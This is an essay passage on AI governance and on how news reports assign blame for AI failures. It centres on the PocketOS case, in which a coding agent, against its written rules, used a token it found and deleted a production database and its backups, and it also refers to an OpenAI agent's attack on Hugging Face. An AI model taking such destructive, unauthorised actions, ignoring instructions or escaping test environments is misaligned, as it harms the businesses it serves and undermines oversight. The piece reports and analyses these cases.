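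In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, so they see no point in asking companies to test more carefully. They want an international treaty that would put the most powerful chips in monitored sites and ban research on more efficient ways of training AI. They suggest that owning nine of the best chips of 2024 without supervision should be illegal, and that governments should be ready to destroy a data centre that violated the treaty.

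Yudkowsky and Soares offer the clearest counterexample to the claim that blaming the model leads to a fix inside the company. They blame only what a model might become, and for that reason they would take the decision to build it away from companies. The *Statement* would also take that decision away from companies, but one of its two conditions for lifting the ban is technical, and the laboratories might do much of the research needed to meet it.

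Neither proposal answers all of the critics' complaints. OpenAI's model was not superintelligent, so the prohibition would not have stopped the July test. The chip limits would have stopped it, but they would also have stopped most of the AI industry. Neither proposal deals with insurers' algorithms, chatbots that encourage dependency or other systems that do what their owners want.

Seeing AI as a tool under human control doesn't reliably lead people to demand strict regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control without technical breakthroughs. Critics of the word "rogue" would agree with much of that. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against drastic policies based on fear of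 superintelligence, which they think would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. They prefer resilience and rules for particular dangerous uses, like the circuit breakers that halt trading after a sudden fall in share prices.

One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes their view that control needs no breakthroughs but accepts that their policies may be correct. It does not call for a pause either, and warns against slowing Western defences while adversaries speed up. So some people who think AI could escape control want a treaty, others want to hurry, and people who think it is an ordinary tool can oppose both.

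### A request for restraint and privilege

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the danger of AI to argue for a deliberate slowdown of its development and an exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could agree to slow down. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports his warning that agents might be able to shut down the internet within six months.

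The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could look like a cartel's agreement to produce less, even if its members sincerely want to prevent a disaster. Sam Altman backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown but said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Four customers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, building their complaint from the companies' public statements, including both men's (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In Europe, the companies have no equivalent authority to ask for a waiver (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

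Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, distrusted the request. He said he becomes alarmed when companies seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the rules keep newcomers out and the exemption lets the established companies cooperate. "Everyone should be deeply suspicious," he said, adding that this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026) also criticised the request, calling it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, a magazine that favours tough antitrust enforcement. But some senators had tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

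Ferguson's suspicion is about motive and doesn't refute the warning. A fire safety company profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Amodei's argument also has force when one company pauses alone, because its rivals could carry on. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its earlier promise to stop, and an agreement would remove that reason.

A waiver would let companies agree among themselves how fast to go, what counted as a breach and when to speed up again. Such an agreement would be a real restraint, but its weakness is that the companies would police it themselves. If Congress set the limit, the companies would need no waiver to obey it, and smaller developers could argue in public about where it should fall. But Congress hasn't passed such a law, and Amodei might reasonably want something that could start sooner.

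A narrower option is for regulators to say which kinds of cooperation are already legal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation between rivals fits within existing antitrust law or needs such guidance. If companies knew what the law allowed, they could share what they learn about escapes from test environments without agreeing to hold back their products. This would help more with the failures of July, which came partly from gaps in monitoring and barriers, than with the race.

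### How much does the word explain?

There is some evidence that talking about alignment narrows the remedies. The White House signatories promised to monitor "alignment" but made no similar promise about who may launch a risky test or overrule a warning, at least in the terms reporters described. It also gives more influence to machine learning researchers, who are most of the experts on why a model cheated. Many of them work at the companies or depend on them for access.

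Company interest explains more of the pattern, because its effects are easier to see. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that a draft of Trump's June order proposed a voluntary government review of models up to 90 days before release, and that people in the industry pushed to shorten that to about two weeks. Officials were also careful to avoid anything that resembled licensing. The companies had an obvious commercial reason to want a shorter wait, regardless of what anyone called a model's failures. The framework the government developed under the order was not public, and in September the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition's letter urging Trump to release it.

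Politics also helped leave the remedies to the companies. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch wrongdoers. Ferguson insists that agents are tools, but he thinks it is too early for new laws, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. He is suspicious of the companies' language and lobbying, yet his position leaves much of the prevention to them. If the misalignment framing were the main reason for relying on the companies, officials who reject it should favour stronger outside rules, and Ferguson doesn't.

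OpenAI has made commitments under both the EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord, which use similar language about misalignment. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents to regulators, while the accord requires no report to anyone outside the company. Since the company and the term are the same in both cases, the difference must come from something else, most plausibly what each government was willing to impose.

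Companies themselves treat misalignment as more than an engineering matter. Duball reports that in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits" could cause real harm, and that the company might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

The framing may affect research more than law, but there is little data. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety, a category far broader than alignment, made up about 2% of AI research. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for research or spending on holding AI companies accountable, so the idea that alignment draws money away from accountability remains untested. Both may be short of money because most of it goes into making models more capable.

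OpenAI's record suggests that technical fixes can also need outside oversight. In 2023 the company described alignment as a technical problem and promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". An outside body with the power to check whether OpenAI kept its promise would have helped alignment research too.

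## Can a report of an AI failure name both the system's behaviour and the people's decisions?

Regulators, judges, customers and anyone else who checks on an AI company from outside need an account of what went wrong, and most people get theirs from the news. In September 2026 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose style rules many American newsrooms follow, warned journalists that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." It asked them to explain instead what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

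Anika Collier Navaroli discussed the warning a month later in her Columbia Journalism Review advice column, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026). She thinks journalists who repeat the companies' humanlike descriptions of their products make it harder to hold the companies accountable. She advises reporters to ask experts, such as colleagues trained in statistics or data science, and to read critics such as Eryk Salvaggio and Emily Bender. This is good advice, but a reporter who consulted only critics of agent language would not hear from the people who study why agents cheat.

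Navaroli also tells a story about a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help. The child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had "escaped containment", she writes. The story works because it includes both the child's initiative and the hotel's weak password. But comparing an AI to a child is in tension with the AP's rule, because a child does want things.

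The AP's list is also incomplete, because it covers who built a system but not who gave it instructions and access. The omission matters little when one company does all of this, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case, but most businesses use agents that somebody else built.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted a long account of how an AI agent deleted its data. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, this is what happened on Friday 24 April 2026:

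1. A coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a problem with login details and set about fixing it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also had the power to delete data.
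4. The agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

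A short news item might read like this:

On Friday, an AI coding agent deleted a company's database and all its backups in nine seconds without authorization, then produced a written admission of fault.

Real coverage came close to this. Computing ran the headline *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, notes that the monitor's entries are not its official view. Both the article and the entry also reported a 30-hour outage, which seems to be a misreading. When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting about 30 hours to hear whether Railway could recover the data.

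A fuller version might read like this:

On Friday a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to take bookings. PocketOS had given the agent a routine task on a test copy of its system. When the agent ran into a login problem, it deleted a storage volume without asking, although it had written instructions not to guess. It used an access token that PocketOS had left in an unrelated file, and PocketOS says it didn't know the token could delete data. Railway, the cloud provider, required no confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume, so the command deleted those too. Cursor, which makes the coding tool, advertises guardrails against destructive commands, but they did not stop this one. The agent ran on a model from Anthropic, and it is not clear whether Anthropic knew the model might do this.

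### Four companies and their decisions

The AP's question about who built the system has at least two answers here, Anthropic and Cursor, and neither company made the decisions that gave the agent its access. In Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a consultant's article, the author counts users, who make the immediate request, as a third layer of control alongside developers and deployers. He adds that "developer" is too broad a word, because a model maker, an application company and a business customer can each control a different part of what an agent does. Applied to PocketOS, with Railway added, the division looks like this:

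| Company | What it did | What might have prevented or limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | Trained a model that guessed when it should have asked | Training the model to ask before deleting anything |
| Cursor, the tool maker | Let the agent send the command, despite advertising guardrails | Requiring a person to approve any command that deletes data |
| Railway, the cloud provider | Gave the token wide powers, asked for no confirmation and kept the backups with the data | Narrower tokens, a delay before deletion and separate backups |
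| PocketOS, the customer | Left the token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach and a copy of the data with another provider |

Crane thinks Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's, because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. Railway's later changes support him. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, and quotes its admission that, until that week, a deletion requested by a program ran immediately, "with no way to undo it". Railway already delayed deletions for 48 hours when a customer made them in its web dashboard, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, and it has now extended the delay to programs. So the company had guarded against people deleting data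 by mistake but had not given programs the same protection, although it was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its service.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the "rogue" agent had bypassed the delay, which suggests that it got past a barrier, but the route it used had never had one.

PocketOS's own part is easy to miss in Crane's account, because he wrote it and had already contacted lawyers. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. That is a fair answer to critics such as The Daily WTF, a programming humour site that mocked him in *Empty Pockets* for keeping it with his code, but it doesn't explain why he relied on Railway's backups. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane calls this "buried", but a company whose customers couldn't work without its data had good reason to keep a copy elsewhere. He now gives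 other Railway customers much the same advice.

Cursor had more warning than PocketOS. Crane writes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" after an agent kept running commands although its user had told it not to run anything. Cursor therefore knew that an agent could ignore a written instruction. It is less clear what Anthropic knew, and Crane left the model's responsibility for a later article.

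Both Railway and the victim, Crane, described the AI in human terms. The title of Railway's post on the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, attributes a desire to the AI and makes the AI the customer's. The opening compares the deletion to a television show in which an AI "goes rogue". This fits what critics of agent language might expect, that anthropomorphic words come from companies with something to hide. But Crane also wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" and called its explanation a confession, in a post that mainly attacks two companies. He wanted readers to get past what he called the surface story, "AI deleted some data, oops".

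### What the "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the model generated a list of the rules it had broken. Crane treats the list as the agent's testimony, "on the record, in writing". It is weaker evidence than the command itself, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible apology whether or not it describes the cause. The written reasoning of OpenAI's agents is more useful, because they produced it before and during the attack on Hugging Face.

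The agent's confession also cites a rule that it didn't strictly break. The rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them, and deleting a volume at a cloud provider isn't a git command. A careful reading of the rule would still have stopped the agent. The agent did clearly break the rule against guessing, because it assumed that the deletion would affect only the test copy.

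A reporter could write, "Asked for an explanation, the model produced a statement that it had guessed and broken its rules." Readers would then learn what the statement contained without taking it for an admission of guilt.

### When plain language misleads

Suppose an editor who dislikes "rogue" rewrites the story like this:

A software company lost its database on Friday when an automated coding tool deleted it using the company's own access token.

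Every word is true, but most readers would probably conclude that an employee had given the tool the wrong command, or that the tool had run as its makers designed it. People expect tools to do what their users tell them to do. But nobody at PocketOS asked for a deletion, and the same agent might have done the same task many times without deleting anything.

According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who compares agents to tools, told his Reuters audience that when companies claimed a system had gone out of control, audit trails later showed that it had done what someone told it to do. That doesn't describe the PocketOS deletion. Brinsa concedes that the agent broke its written rules but says it never exceeded the access "it had been handed". He is right about what the token allowed, but "handed" is misleading because PocketOS had only left the token in a file, which isn't the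 same as giving it to the agent.

Accounts that start with the people can make the same mistake. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* blames the deletion partly on a decision to let an AI agent reach the company's live code. According to Crane, nobody made that decision. PocketOS had set the agent to work on the test copy and mistakenly left the token within reach. Describing an oversight as a decision makes the company look reckless when it may only have been careless. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026), an opinion piece about the Hugging Face attack, says OpenAI failed to constrain behaviour "it had prompted" and concludes, "Human failures all around." OpenAI's training did encourage the behaviour, but "prompted" could suggest that somebody had requested it.

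A business owner who reads the tool version may decide to be more careful about what she asks her agents to do. That wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose request was harmless. The fuller version gives her a reason to search her files for old tokens and find out where her backups are.

The fuller version avoids the mistake mainly through a few short phrases. Readers learn from "without asking anyone" that nobody ordered the deletion, and from the mention of the written rules that somebody had tried to prevent this sort of thing. The report describes the agent by what it did (it ran into a problem, used a token, deleted a volume), so readers don't have to decide whether it had a mind, which people who argue about agent language disagree on. It also separates what each company did from what the agent did with the result. It would be better if it added that Cursor had seen agents ignore instructions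 before, because readers might otherwise still think that nobody could have predicted the deletion.

The fuller version is more than five times as long as the short one, and many people read only headlines. A headline can still include both the system's behaviour and a human decision. "AI agent deletes company database; cloud provider had no confirmation step" has 11 words, the same as Computing's headline. It leaves out PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic, but readers can still ask about the cloud provider. Anyone writing a headline this short has to choose one human decision and so judge which mattered most.

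Computing did mention the cloud provider, Railway, below its headline, in the line "Then the cloud provider wiped the backups, too". That made it sound as if Railway had taken a second step, but the agent's one command had deleted everything, including the backups.

### What Congress could ask

Crane could write his account because the deletion happened in his own systems and he was angry enough to publish it. The public knew much less about the Hugging Face attack at first. In August, TNW, a technology news site, pointed out that every fact Congress was asking about had come from a blog post by the company that caused the incident. A reporter can't name the person who overruled a warning if the company doesn't disclose the warning, so a complete account may require someone with the power to demand records.

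Members of Congress have asked about both the agents and the people, often in the same letter. In a letter to OpenAI, the office of Representative Greg Casar raised the possibility that "a rogue AI model" had hacked other firms "in defiance of human commands". Casar and his colleagues also asked OpenAI to publish its logs. They attributed another incident to "a misconfiguration and the model's ability to exploit a security vulnerability", which comes close to naming both the people's decisions and the system's behaviour but doesn't say who misconfigured the system.

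The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) focused on the company, asking how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its tests. Senator Hawley's letter to OpenAI addressed both the system's behaviour and the company's decisions. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he asked 16 questions, referred to "AI models going rogue" and described the company's reported failure to act on what it had discovered. In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing the AI companies, asked the narrower question of what happened after Hugging Face repelled the attack and before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI's August report partly answered that question.

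*Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, a 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, proposes that incident reports state what the system did, what permissions it had, which safeguards failed and what the company changed afterwards. Such a report on PocketOS would contain most of the fuller version. California's law requires only a short, plain statement of what happened. The proposal would be stronger if companies also had to report who granted the permissions and what warnings they had received, because an investigator needs those facts to tell an accident from negligence.

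The Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute, wants Congress to look beyond single mistakes. The day before the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing, Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urged the government to evaluate "systemic failures" to inform meaningful regulation. He used "rogue" in his title and still directed investigators to the failures around the agents. In PocketOS's case, investigators looking for systemic failures would ask why cloud providers let programs delete data with fewer checks than people face, and whether other providers do the same. They could miss that question if they examined only one agent's behaviour.

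A week later, the Brennan Center's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) added that safeguards must also cover risky uses of models behind closed doors. That would include OpenAI's hacking test. Closed-door use also affects reporting. If an agent inside an AI company deletes the company's own data or switches off one of its monitors, no outside victim will post about it. The only people who can describe both the agent's behaviour and the decisions behind it may be those who made the decisions.
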